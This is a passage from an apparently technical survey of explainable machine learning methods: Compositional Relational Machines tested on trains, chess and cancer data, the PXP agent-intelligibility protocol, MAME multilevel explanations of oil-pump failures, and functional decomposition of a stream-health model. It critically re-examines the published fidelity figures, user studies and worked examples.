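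To improve the odds, Srinivasan and colleagues filter features by support and precision in their experiments. Support is the number of training examples that have the feature, and precision is the fraction of those that belong to the class of interest. Filtering removes many unhelpful features, but strict thresholds could also discard useful intermediate ones. In our example, only half of the trains with "a short car and a closed car" are eastbound, yet that feature is one step away from the one that separates the trains perfectly.

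Once the structure is in place, training changes only the weights. The network calculates the probability of each class for a batch of examples. Ordinary gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly to reduce a loss, typically minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The features keep their meanings throughout, so nobody has to guess afterwards what a node represents, as is often necessary with learned concepts in other networks.

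Before a step on Train 2, the machine gives westbound a probability of 0.73, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from node 6 to West rises from 1.5 to 1.527, and the weight from node 6 to East falls from 0.5 to 0.473. The weights into nodes 4 and 6 also rise slightly. After the step, the probability of westbound for Train 2 is 0.76, and the probability of eastbound for Train 1 has fallen from 0.88 to 0.87.

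The weight from node 5 to East stays at 1, and the weight into node 5 stays at 2, because node 5 output 0 for this train and small changes to those weights would not have affected the prediction. Training therefore adjusts the weights around a feature only on examples that have the feature. If only three trains in the training set have a feature, those three determine its weights, which is another reason to require a minimum level of support.

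### The explanation graph

To explain a prediction, the method first chooses a node. According to the README copied by Ecosyste.ms, it does this with layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 technique that starts with an output and divides it backwards among the nodes that produced it. In the technique's simplest form, each node's share is proportional to its contribution. The method then takes the node with the largest share in the last layer before the class scores.

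For Train 1, the predicted class is eastbound, with a score of 3.5. Node 5 contributed 3 and node 6 contributed 0.5, so the method picks node 5. The explanation graph consists of this node and all the nodes that feed it, directly or through others, along with their features:

- Train 1 has a short closed car (node 5).
  - It has a short car and a closed car, and the two are the same car (node 4, with the variables equated).
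    - It has a short car (node 1).
    - It has a closed car (node 2).

This is a self-decomposing explanation, which means it includes its own breakdown. A reader can unpack any part down to basic components, or stop at the first line if that is enough.

Every feature in the graph is true of the train. A node can receive relevance only if its output isn't zero, which requires its feature to be true. Since the operations only add conditions, the features below it must be true as well. LIME can give a property a large coefficient without any such guarantee about how it relates to other properties. The graph guarantees that each statement is true of the train, but not how important it is to the prediction.

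The way the features combine is an essential part of the explanation. Train 2 also has a short car and a closed car, so the features at the bottom of the graph don't distinguish the trains on their own. In the 2018 explanations, the conditions in a group completely determined its meaning. Here the meaning can also depend on an equation between variables, and an explanation that omitted the equation would be seriously misleading.

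The explanation specifies the train but leaves the cars as variables, so it doesn't identify *which* car is short and closed. This hardly matters with two cars, but it might with a molecule of forty atoms. *HyDI* (2026), which combines a neural network with ILP rules to classify molecules, traces which atom satisfies each variable. For N-methylpyrazole, for example, it can relate the rule for pyrazoles to particular atoms. A similar step seems possible for CRMs, since checking a feature already involves looking for cars that satisfy it.

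Train 2 shows a more serious problem. Its westbound score of 1.5 comes entirely from node 6, so the explanation is that the train has a short car, a closed car and a long car. This is true, but it is equally true of Train 1, which the same machine predicts to be eastbound. Train 2 differs from Train 1 because it lacks a short closed car, but the node for that feature outputs 0, so it gets no relevance and cannot appear in the explanation.

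The problem would be even worse for a train with two long open cars. The gates of nodes 4, 5 and 6 would all be closed, so both scores would be 0 and there would be no relevance to divide. A larger network would probably have some feature that fits such a train, but the difficulty remains whenever the real reason is that something is absent.

The 2018 method had the same limitation, but its fidelity measure would have lowered the score of a rule that covered both of our trains. Choosing a node by its relevance involves no such check. We can measure how well a whole CRM matches a black box by its predictive fidelity, but that figure doesn't apply to the single feature at the top of an explanation, which may be a poor predictor by itself.

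The explanation also omits the weights and all the other nodes. This matters little for Train 1, where node 5 supplied 86% of the winning score. But if forty nodes had contributed about equally, the chosen one would account for roughly a fortieth of the score. Readers couldn't tell this from its graph, so it would be sensible to show them the node's share as well.

Deeper graphs also make explanations longer. If every node has two inputs, a graph with two layers above the simple features can have up to 7 nodes, and one with five layers can have up to 63. It is useful to be able to unpack every node, but few people will want to read all 63. Other designs keep explanations short in different ways. *Neural Reasoning Networks* (Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes networks that produce explanations as text, and reports that these are shorter than those of the methods it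 compared.

### Explaining a black box

To explain a black box, the CRM learns from the black box's predictions. The two models can use different inputs, as long as both inputs are available for each example. For instance, the black box might take a picture of a train while the CRM takes a list of the train's cars.

A review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano divides symbolic methods into knowledge extraction, knowledge injection, and hybrid systems that combine neural and symbolic parts. Using a CRM to explain an existing network would probably count as knowledge extraction, since it produces a symbolic account of that network. A CRM that makes the predictions itself seems closer to a hybrid system.

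When someone asks about a new prediction, the black box and the CRM both classify the case. The CRM returns its explanation graph if they agree and an empty explanation if they don't. Suppose the black box predicts that Train 2 is eastbound and the CRM predicts westbound. The CRM's graph would give reasons for a class that the black box didn't choose, so returning nothing is better.

Under this policy, the share of cases that receive an explanation equals the share on which the two models agree, so lower fidelity means fewer explanations. Surrogate A in the earlier loan table would have explained four of the five predictions, and Surrogate B only two.

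The CRM should disagree with the black box more often, and so leave more predictions unexplained, where the black box does something that the CRM's features can't capture. Those may well be the predictions people most want to understand. For example, an applicant with an ordinary credit record might get a clear explanation while one with a strange record gets none. When an explanation is empty, the CRM may be wrong rather than the black box.

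The test is fairly weak in the other direction. It compares only the predicted classes, so a black box that gives eastbound a probability of 0.51 agrees with a CRM that gives it 0.99. With two equally common classes, a surrogate that picked classes at random would pass half the time.

The CRM and the black box can also make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose the closed car comes first in Train 1 and second in Train 2, and the black box predicts "eastbound" whenever the first car is closed. Its predictions for both trains match our CRM's, so the CRM's explanation will be that Train 1 is eastbound because it has a short closed car, even though the black box doesn't use car length. If we reverse the order of the cars in Train 2, the black box switches to eastbound but the CRM still predicts westbound. The user then gets no explanation for Train 2 and still gets the wrong one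 for Train 1.

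## What the relational machine reproduced on trains, chess and cancer data

We can measure how often a Compositional Relational Machine (CRM) matches a prediction but gives the wrong reason only on problems where the right reasons are known. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* tests CRMs on two such problems, one with trains and one with chess positions, and then on ten cancer datasets, where the right reasons are unknown.

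### Counting correct reasons

For each class, Srinivasan and colleagues list the rules they would accept as a reason for predicting it. The only rule listed for eastbound trains is "has a short closed car". The CRM's explanation for a prediction is consistent if the explanation graph contains at least one rule accepted for the predicted class and none accepted for another class. Explanatory fidelity is the share of cases with a consistent explanation.

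An explanation counts as a success if the accepted rule appears anywhere in the graph of the most relevant node. The CRMs in these experiments combined features up to three levels deep, so a graph could have as many as 15 nodes. For example, if the top line for a train is "has a short closed car and a long car", the explanation succeeds because "has a short closed car" is one of the nodes underneath. The top line does guarantee that the train is eastbound, but someone who read only that line would think the long car mattered.

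The lists for westbound trains and for legal chess positions are empty. If the definition were taken literally, every westbound train would therefore count as a failure, and no CRM could score much above 0.5 on the trains. The published scores evidently count a westbound train as a success if its graph doesn't contain the eastbound rule. Only the eastbound trains test the explanations, because westbound trains always meet this condition. Every feature in an explanation graph is true of the train, and no westbound train has a short closed car.

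### Trains

Michalski's puzzle has only ten trains, so Srinivasan and colleagues generated 1,000 more, about half of them eastbound. They used 700 for training and 300 for testing. The "black box" was just a program that applied the rule about short closed cars, so matching its predictions meant classifying the trains correctly.

The CRM matched all 300 test predictions and had an explanatory fidelity of 1.0. Picking a feature at random from those true of the train scored 0.4. Westbound trains pass automatically, so only the roughly 150 eastbound trains test the explanations, and each had the accepted rule in its graph.

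This is a good result on an easy problem. A CRM can build "has a short closed car" from two simple features in two steps. The filters also favoured this feature, since they required support of at least 10 and precision of at least 0.5, and every train that has it is eastbound. A real black box might use several rules at once, or something the background knowledge can't express.

### Illegal chess positions

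The chess problem uses positions with three pieces: the White King, a white rook and the Black King. It is White's turn, and the task is to tell whether the position is illegal, meaning that it could not occur in a game. There were 10,000 positions for training and 10,000 for testing, about a third of them illegal. Srinivasan and colleagues accepted four reasons:

- The rook and the Black King are on the same file (column).
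- The rook and the Black King are on the same rank (row).
- The White King and the rook are on the same square.
- The kings' files are adjacent, and so are their ranks.

In the first two cases Black would be in check on White's turn, so Black's last move must have broken the rules. The list differs from the exact definition in about 40 of 10,000 positions, because the White King sometimes stands between the other two pieces and blocks the check.

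In one published success, the White King is on d7, the rook on e1 and the Black King on e6. The CRM's graph contains the rule that the rook and the Black King share a file. This is a correct reason the position is illegal, but the position is also illegal because the kings are diagonally adjacent. An explanation needs to include only one of these reasons to get the maximum score on the measure.

The CRM classified all 10,000 test positions correctly, so its predictive fidelity was again 1.0. However, 1,044 of its explanations were faulty, which gives an explanatory fidelity of 0.9.

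That figure is misleadingly high. Legal positions pass almost automatically, just as westbound trains do, so nearly all the faults must be among the roughly 3,300 illegal positions. About 32% of those had a faulty explanation, which puts explanatory fidelity on them at about 0.68. The random baseline for chess, 0.7, also looks less impressive given that 67% of the positions are legal.

### Nineteen kinds of fault

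Srinivasan and colleagues sorted the faulty explanations into 19 kinds, some much worse than others. Many come from the word "adjacent", which in this background knowledge also covers files or ranks that are the same. Suppose the White King is on e4, the rook on d1 and the Black King on e5. The accepted reason the position is illegal is that the kings' files and ranks are both adjacent. A typical faulty explanation would be that the kings are on the *same* file and on adjacent ranks. This is true and does make the position illegal, but it fails the test because it is narrower than the accepted rule and would not cover a White King on d4.

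Other explanations were simply incorrect, and picked up on accidental features of the position. To see how that can happen, take the same position and imagine this explanation:

"The kings are on adjacent ranks, and the rook is on a file adjacent to the Black King's."

Both statements are true here, but they are also true if we move the White King to a4, and that position is legal. Among all possible placements of the three pieces, about 64% of those that fit this description are illegal, compared with about a third overall. The feature is therefore useful evidence for a classifier, though it doesn't itself make a position illegal.

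A CRM can give a bad reason like this one and still predict correctly, because the prediction adds up the contributions of many nodes while the explanation shows only one of them and its ancestors. If the White King moves to a4, other nodes can offset this feature's error and produce the right answer. The explanation omits those nodes, so it can be wrong even when predictive fidelity is 1.0.

The CRM's faults were easy to diagnose because its features use ordinary chess terms. Srinivasan and colleagues could see that many explanations had "same" where "adjacent" belonged. Michael Bain, who had written the definitions, confirmed that "adjacent" was meant to include "same". The problem would have been much harder to diagnose from a list of numerical weights.

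### Ten sets of cancer data

In the cancer experiments, the black box is a graph neural network, which processes a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The data come from the US National Cancer Institute and cover ten cell lines, with about 3,000 molecules for each. The task is to predict a molecule's effect on the cells, measured by the concentration needed to halve their growth. The background knowledge defines almost 100 relations for rings and functional groups, such as amides and ethers.

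The first two columns of numbers below give predictive fidelity to the graph network, for the CRM and for a baseline that always guesses the majority class. The last three give accuracy against the true answers, with the CRM's predictions decided by a majority vote of three machines.

| Cell line | CRM fidelity | Baseline fidelity | CRM accuracy | Graph network accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
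| 786_0 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| A498 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| A549_ATCC | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| ACHN | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| BT_549 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| CAKI_1 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| CCRF_CEM | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| COLO_205 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| DLD_1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
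| DMS_114 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

On average, the CRM matched 81% of the graph network's predictions, and the baseline matched 66%. The CRM would therefore leave about a fifth of the predictions unexplained.

The CRM's two highest fidelity scores came on DLD_1 and DMS_114, the two datasets where it fell below the baseline. On DLD_1, the baseline's score of 1.00 means that the graph network put every test molecule, or very nearly every one, in the same class. The network's accuracy there also equals the baseline's. A rule that always gives the same answer would fully describe the network's behaviour on this dataset, but the CRM's fidelity was only 0.90. On DMS_114, the network was almost as one-sided, and the CRM fell below the baseline by only 0.02.

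Without these two cell lines, the CRM's average fidelity falls slightly to 0.79 and the baseline's falls to 0.59, so the CRM's lead grows from 15 points to 20. The CRM disagrees with the network on about 21% of molecules, roughly half the baseline's 41%. That is a real achievement for a machine with about 330 simple features, but it leaves a lot of the network's behaviour unexplained.

Nobody can calculate explanatory fidelity for the cancer data, because there is no list of accepted reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues show one explanation graph as an illustration, without an expert's assessment. On chess, where every prediction matched the black box's, about a third of the explanations for illegal positions were faulty. There is no particular reason to expect better explanations on the cancer data, where the predictions matched less well and the black box was a neural network instead of a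 short list of rules.

### Fidelity with several machines

Because a CRM's structure is partly random, building it again gives a somewhat different machine. On the 786_0 data, Srinivasan and colleagues used this to raise predictive fidelity:

| Number of CRMs | Predictive fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.85 |

They counted a prediction as matched if *any* of the machines agreed with the graph network, reasoning that any agreeing machine can supply the explanation. With only two classes, this makes the score almost meaningless, because whenever two machines disagree, one of them must agree with the network. A machine that always answers "positive" and another that always answers "negative" would together have a fidelity of 1.0.

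A coin flip would match the network half the time. With two flips, at least one would match 75% of the time, and with three, 87.5% of the time, beating the three CRMs. Adding one coin flip to the first CRM would also give 87.5%, since the flip would match half of the 25% that the CRM missed.

The second CRM matched only 8 of those 25 percentage points, and the third matched 2 of the remaining 17. The CRMs evidently tend to miss the same molecules, perhaps because they all lack some feature that the graph network uses. This overlap is more informative than the rise to 0.85, and it suggests that adding more CRMs of the same kind would not help much.

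The rule also affects which explanations users see. If the second CRM also matches 75% of predictions by itself, the two machines disagree on 16% of molecules. For each of these, one machine produces an explanation for "positive" and the other for "negative", and the user sees the one that matches the network's answer. If the network had given the opposite answer, the user would have seen the other explanation.

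A majority vote would be a fairer test of fidelity, because it would combine the machines' answers into one before any comparison with the network's. Srinivasan and colleagues used a majority vote to measure accuracy, but didn't report fidelity that way.

### The CRM as a predictor

On the cancer data, replacing the graph network with CRMs trained on the true answers would reduce accuracy somewhat. Three CRMs voting together were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the graph network. They matched the network on DLD_1 but were less accurate on the other nine cell lines, by 9 percentage points on COLO_205 and by 2 to 6 points on the other eight.

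Always guessing the majority class is right 58% of the time. The graph network is about 12 points more accurate than that and the CRMs about 7, so the five points lost by switching to CRMs are around 40% of the network's improvement over guessing. On DMS_114, the CRMs were 8 points less accurate than guessing the majority class.

A deep relational machine with 500 randomly selected features also averaged 70%. It uses relational features and isn't a graph network, so relational features alone don't seem to explain the CRM's lower accuracy. Srinivasan and colleagues note that those features were much more complex than the CRM's. They call their comparison preliminary because the results also depend on the filters, the depth limit and the number of features drawn for each layer. Better settings might close some of the gap.

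### Later work by the same researchers

Later tests of CRMs are hard to find. Dash, one of the designers, presented the same train, chess and cancer evaluations in the December 2024 talk. Ecosyste.ms lists no releases of the code and no updates in the two years before its entry. The evidence for CRMs still seems to come from the original experiments.

Two of the other designers, Srinivasan and Baskar, have worked on a related problem: how to tell whether a person and a model understand each other's explanations. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, proposed a protocol called PXP, in which the two sides take turns sending a prediction and an explanation. Each message also carries a tag:

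- *Ratify* means that the sender agrees with both the other side's prediction and its explanation.
- *Revise* means that the sender disagreed with one of them and has changed its own model.
- *Refute* means that the sender disagrees with one of them and has not changed its model.
- *Reject* means that the sender disagrees with both.

An exchange counts as intelligible to one side if that side ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both sides.

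PXP treats a correct prediction with a bad explanation as a disagreement, whereas a CRM used to explain a black box supplies its explanation as soon as the predicted classes match. In Baskar and colleagues' example, a "Lucky Machine" makes the right prediction by chance and explains it with gibberish. The person refutes the explanation, so the exchange is not intelligible to them.

They also found milder cases in an earlier study of chest X-rays, where a decision tree diagnosed Covid from features that neural networks had extracted. A senior radiologist reviewed 30 of its diagnoses and judged 21 correct, but found the explanation incomplete or wrong for 4 of those 21. The sample is small, but the radiologist caught the same kind of problem as in chess without a list of accepted rules prepared in advance.

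In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) tried PXP with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of a CRM. The model diagnosed 20 X-rays and planned the synthesis of 20 drug molecules. For the X-rays, a database of radiologists' reports took the human's place, and a second language model judged whether two explanations agreed. For the molecules, one of the researchers, a chemist, responded directly. The exchanges were two-way intelligible for 19 of the X-rays and 18 of the molecules. The chemist and the model agreed almost immediately on 8 molecules, and on 7 more after some refutations and revisions.

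PXP has attracted some attention from people who design ways for AI systems to communicate, and *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) and *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) both describe it. A high PXP score is different from high explanatory fidelity, because the tags record whether the two sides agree, not how the model reached its answer. A single "ratify" or "revise" is enough if no "reject" follows. A language model that rewrites its explanation after a chemist objects may have learned some chemistry, or it may only be deferring to the chemist. In further trials with two chemists, Mestha and colleagues dropped the requirement that the model revise its answer only if this improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. The model could then accept a chemist's feedback, and so count as understanding it, without its predictions improving.

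## Pump failures explained at several levels of detail

The chemistry rules and the Compositional Relational Machine (CRM) both break a reason into simpler reasons. An explanation can also have levels based on how the cases are grouped, with one account of all cases, a few accounts of large groups, and a separate account of each case. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues did this with MAME, a method they presented in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. Newer methods form groups that are easier to check.

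Building up from single cases is a slightly older idea. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) proposed explaining each case separately, then merging similar explanations until they covered the whole model. They assumed that similar cases usually have similar explanations.

### A tree of explanations

MAME's main example uses four years of sensor readings from pumps in 2,500 oil wells, including speed, torque, casing pressure, production and efficiency. Engineers had sorted the failures into three kinds: worn-out pumps, sand in the pump, and physical defects, which they called "reservoir" failures. Reservoir failures were the hardest to identify. The black box was a seven-layer neural network that predicted the probability of a reservoir failure.

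MAME arranges its explanations of such a network in a tree. Each leaf explains one case with a short list of coefficients, as LIME does. The root has a single list for the whole model, and each node in between has a list for a group of cases.

The nodes under a MAME explanation are alternatives to it that cover fewer cases and can contradict it, whereas the nodes under a feature in the CRM's explanation graph are the components of that feature. Moving down the MAME tree gives a reader more accurate explanations of fewer pumps, but it doesn't define anything in simpler terms, since the root and the leaves are all flat lists of coefficients.

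### The three terms of the objective

MAME finds all the coefficients together by minimising

Σᵢ Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z)(f(z) − z·θᵢ)² + Σᵢ αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ + β Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

θᵢ is the list of coefficients for case i. The first term, as in LIME, measures how far the linear formula z·θᵢ is from the black box's output f(z). It adds up the squared differences between the two over altered copies z of each case xᵢ (15 for each pump case), with a larger weight ψ for copies closer to xᵢ.

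The second term adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero and keeps the lists short.

The third term penalises differences between explanations. The weight wᵢⱼ is above zero only if someone has linked cases i and j in a similarity graph to indicate that their explanations should be similar. When β is 0, this term disappears and every case gets an ordinary LIME explanation. MAME then raises β in small steps, typically of 1%. Linked explanations move closer together, and MAME merges two cases when their coefficients become practically equal.

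### Four wells, one coefficient each

Suppose there are four wells, A to D, in order of predicted risk. Each explanation has one coefficient, the number of percentage points that the predicted risk rises when the pump runs one step faster. The best separate coefficients are 1, 2, 6 and 9. If we link each well to the next with a weight of 1 and leave out the second term, a simple version of the objective is

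(θ_A − 1)² + (θ_B − 2)² + (θ_C − 6)² + (θ_D − 9)² + β(|θ_A − θ_B| + |θ_B − θ_C| + |θ_C − θ_D|)

| β | A | B | C | D | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | A and B |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | A and B; C and D |
| 12 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | all four |

At first, A's only link pulls its coefficient up, to 1 + β/2. B has a link on each side, and their pulls cancel, so B stays at 2 until A reaches it at β = 2. D falls in the same way until it reaches C at β = 6. Once joined, each pair moves towards the other, and they meet at β = 12.

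The penalty distorts the coefficients. At β = 6, A and B share a coefficient of 3, although neither well's own coefficient is above 2. MAME therefore uses the penalty only to find the groups, then fits a new explanation to each group without the penalty. The new coefficients are 1.5 for A and B, 7.5 for C and D, and 4.5 for all four together.

Merging still makes the explanation less accurate for individual wells. The squared differences from the wells' own coefficients add up to 0 for the leaves, 5 for the two pairs and 41 for the root. The two pairs are a good summary here, but the root's 4.5 doesn't describe any of the wells accurately.

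Merging can distort an explanation much more when the coefficients have different signs. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one input has an effect of +3 per unit in half of all cases and −3 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so a merged explanation could leave out an input that matters in every case. *REPID* (2022) calls this kind of distortion "aggregation bias". *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that it can also hide unfair treatment, because a bias that shows up in explanations of individual cases may vanish from the global one.

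### Fidelity against two simpler methods

Ramamurthy and colleagues compared MAME with two other ways to summarise LIME explanations. SP-LIME selects a varied subset of the explanations without changing them. Two Step, like MAME, builds a tree using a merging penalty, but it starts from finished LIME explanations and doesn't query the black box again while merging.

The comparison used "infidelity", the squared error when the explanation is used to predict how much the black box's output differs between a test case and a fixed reference input. Lower infidelity is better. The table gives averages over all levels of the trees, or over all subset sizes for SP-LIME.

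| Dataset | Black box | SP-LIME | Two Step | MAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | random forest | 38.91 | 37.02 | 37.2 |
| Car fuel economy | neural network | 593.86 | 493.33 | 491.06 |
| Staff retention | random forest | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Staff retention | neural network | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Home-equity loans | random forest | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Home-equity loans | neural network | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
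| Waveforms | random forest | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Waveforms | neural network | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Airline requests | random forest | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Airline requests | neural network | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

MAME was best, or tied for best, in seven of the ten rows. Its overall infidelity was 11% lower than SP-LIME's for random forests and 34% lower for neural networks, but only 2% and 8% lower than Two Step's. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), a reviewer likewise wrote that Two Step already did a very good job.

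Some of the winning scores are also poor in absolute terms. The random forest's output on the waveform data is a probability, so an infidelity of 0.60 means a typical error of about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be partly because the reference input is all zeros, which can be far from the case the explanation was fitted to.

Averages over whole trees also show little about the levels with only a few groups, which are the ones people would read. In their March 2020 preprint, Ramamurthy and colleagues compared the methods at each number of groups. With few groups, MAME matched neural network classifiers better than both alternatives did, but the results for random forests were mixed.

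### What the pump expert recognised

For the pump data, Ramamurthy and colleagues first built a tree without expert knowledge. An expert then looked at a level with four groups, chosen because the data had four prominent types of manufacturer. Two of the groups consisted mainly of progressive cavity pumps, but one came from two manufacturers known for better-producing pumps and the other from the rest. The expert said this split matched experience in the field and trusted the network more as a result.

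This finding is useful because neither the root nor the leaves would have shown it. But the expert's knowledge had already determined the number of groups, and the paper describes only two of the four.

In a second study, the similarity graph included the expert's knowledge as 2,155 links between pumps from the same type of manufacturer. According to the published paper, all four of MAME's groups were then completely homogeneous, while Two Step's were mixed. One MAME group contained non-producing pumps that operators had run to failure at unusually high speed, production and casing pressure. According to the preprint, however, two of MAME's four groups were small and contained a mixture of pumps.

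The links match the manufacturers, so it isn't surprising that the groups do too. The links didn't guarantee this result, since Two Step used the same ones and still produced mixed groups. But because of the links, the result is weak evidence that the network itself treats the manufacturers differently.

### Thirty data scientists guess the model's output

The user study tested whether people could use the middle level to predict a black box's output. Thirty data scientists from three companies played loan officers using a random forest that predicted repayment of home-equity loans. Ten people saw MAME's explanations, ten saw SP-LIME's and ten saw Two Step's. Each display showed the main inputs and average predicted probability of repayment for each of four groups. For each of ten applicants, participants chose the most similar group and guessed the forest's prediction.

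| Method | Mean squared error of guesses | Correct groups out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MAME | 0.033 | 7.5 |
| SP-LIME | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| Two Step | 0.109 | 0.7 |

The MAME group's typical error was about 18 percentage points, compared with 33 for the others. Both differences were statistically significant, and this is the strongest result in MAME's favour.

But the alternatives did strangely badly. People with Two Step's display got 0.7 answers out of 10 correct, while choosing groups at random would give 2.5. Something about that display, or about how the researchers defined the correct group, must have led them away from the expected answer. And if the forest's predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 50% would give an error of 0.083, lower than the error with either alternative. Every participant had an explanation, so the study can't show how much MAME helped compared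 with having none.

### Groups follow the graph

In the first pump study and the tests on public data, Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the cases by the black box's prediction and linked each case only to its neighbours in the list. MAME merges cases only along these links, so every group in such a tree is an unbroken stretch of the list, and the four groups of pumps were four bands of predicted risk. Better-producing pumps may simply have had a lower predicted risk. If so, the split between manufacturers could have appeared even if the same factors drove the network's predictions for all the pumps.

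This graph can also link two cases that have the same prediction for very different reasons, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers objected. Ramamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that the graph biases the tree and recommend building the graph carefully.

Changing the links between our four wells shows how much the graph matters. If we link A to D and B to C with weight 1, and C to D with weight 0.1, then B merges with C at β ≈ 4.2 and A merges with D at β ≈ 7.6. One of the new groups contains both the lowest and the highest coefficient. After refitting, the squared differences for the two groups add up to 40, barely better than the 41 for a single explanation of all four wells.

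In *Recovering Trees with Convex Clustering*, Chi and Steinerberger (2018) proved that when this kind of penalty is used to group data points, weights can be chosen to reproduce any tree exactly, wherever the points lie. They also outlined how to extend the proof to other measures of fit. A tidy tree may therefore reflect the weights much more than the black box.

The tree can keep cases together after their explanations have separated. Ramamurthy and colleagues offer a proof that linked cases never move further apart as β rises, but the claim fails for some graphs. If the weak link joined A to B instead of C to D, A and B would share a coefficient while β was between about 5.2 and 7.1, but at higher β the strong link to D would pull A away again. MAME records every merger as permanent, so it would still show A and B as a group. A newer clustering method, *Tree-Guided L₁-Convex Clustering*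 (2025), adds a constraint that prevents such splits.

### Groups that a reader can check

A group reflects a real regularity in the model if one explanation fits its members well, including members that weren't used to form it, and fits other cases less well. An expert recognizing the group isn't enough to show this. The group also needs a definition we can use to decide whether a new case belongs to it. MAME gives a new case the explanation of the nearest training case, so its groups are lists of examples with no stated boundary.

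Several later methods define groups by readable conditions. In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) applied one to a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. With one curve for each input, the explanation accounted for 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. The software then split the curve for the hour of the day, mainly by whether it was a working day. Working days had two commuting peaks, and other days a single leisure peak. With this split and a smaller one, the explanation accounted for 90.2% of the variance.

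Effector accepts a split only if it raises the explained variance by at least one percentage point. For example, it kept a single curve for the year because splitting it added nothing once the hour's curve was split. The same test would be useful for the pumps. If splitting them by manufacturer hardly improved the match to the network, the groups would describe the pumps better than they describe the network.

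*ReasonX* (2026) lets users choose which group of cases to explain by setting conditions such as "age is at least 20." *ExplainReduce* replaces the tree with a small selection of local explanations and assigns each case to the one that fits it best. On several datasets, five explanations matched the black box about as well as 500 did.

That result suggests that most local explanations are redundant, but also that a case often has several equally good ones, so two pumps can have different coefficients even if the network treats them alike. Sometimes the local detail doesn't help. On census income data, one linear formula for the whole model had a lower average error on new cases than the full set of local explanations, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the cases.

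## Stream health predictions split into main effects and interactions

MAME gave different groups of pumps different coefficients. Functional decomposition instead uses one explanation for all cases. It splits each prediction into a constant plus separate contributions from each input, each pair of inputs, and so on.

*Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid, 2024) proposed a way to calculate these contributions for any black box. In a talk with the same title, Schmid, Köhler and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model that predicts stream health.

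### The stream model

The black box is a random forest from *Explainable machine learning improves interpretability in the predictive modeling of biological stream conditions* (Maloney, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022). A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. This one covers small streams around Chesapeake Bay, on the US east coast, that each drain at most 200 square kilometres.

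The forest predicts an index of biological condition from 0 to 100. Biologists calculate the index from samples of small animals that live on the stream bed, such as insect larvae and snails. The inputs describe climate, land use and the watershed.

Maloney and colleagues used the forest to predict the condition of 95,867 catchments in eight years between 2001 and 2019. They sorted the predictions into "Poor", "FairGood" and "Uncertain", and classed about two-thirds of the total stream length as FairGood in both the first and last years.

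The predictions are meant to fill in streams that nobody has surveyed and to help managers judge what a change in land use would do. For the second purpose, managers need to know which inputs matter and in which direction. (A newer set of models, described by Maloney, Gressler and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term predictive modeling of stream condition suggests wide-spread changes*, covers 360,893 stream reaches in every year from 1985 to 2023. The decomposition concerns the older model.)

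### The general decomposition

For a model F with d inputs, the decomposition is

F(x) = μ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

Here μ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a main effect, the part of the prediction that depends on one input alone, and we can draw it as a curve. Each fⱼₖ is an interaction, a part that depends on two inputs jointly and that separate curves cannot reproduce, and we can draw it as a heatmap. Terms with three or more inputs are much harder to draw. A model with ten inputs has 10 main effects and 45 pairwise interactions, but 968 terms with three or more inputs.

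A small example shows how the terms work. Take the model

f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂

where each input is either 1 or −1, both values are equally common, and the inputs are independent.

| x₁ | x₂ | f | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 3 |

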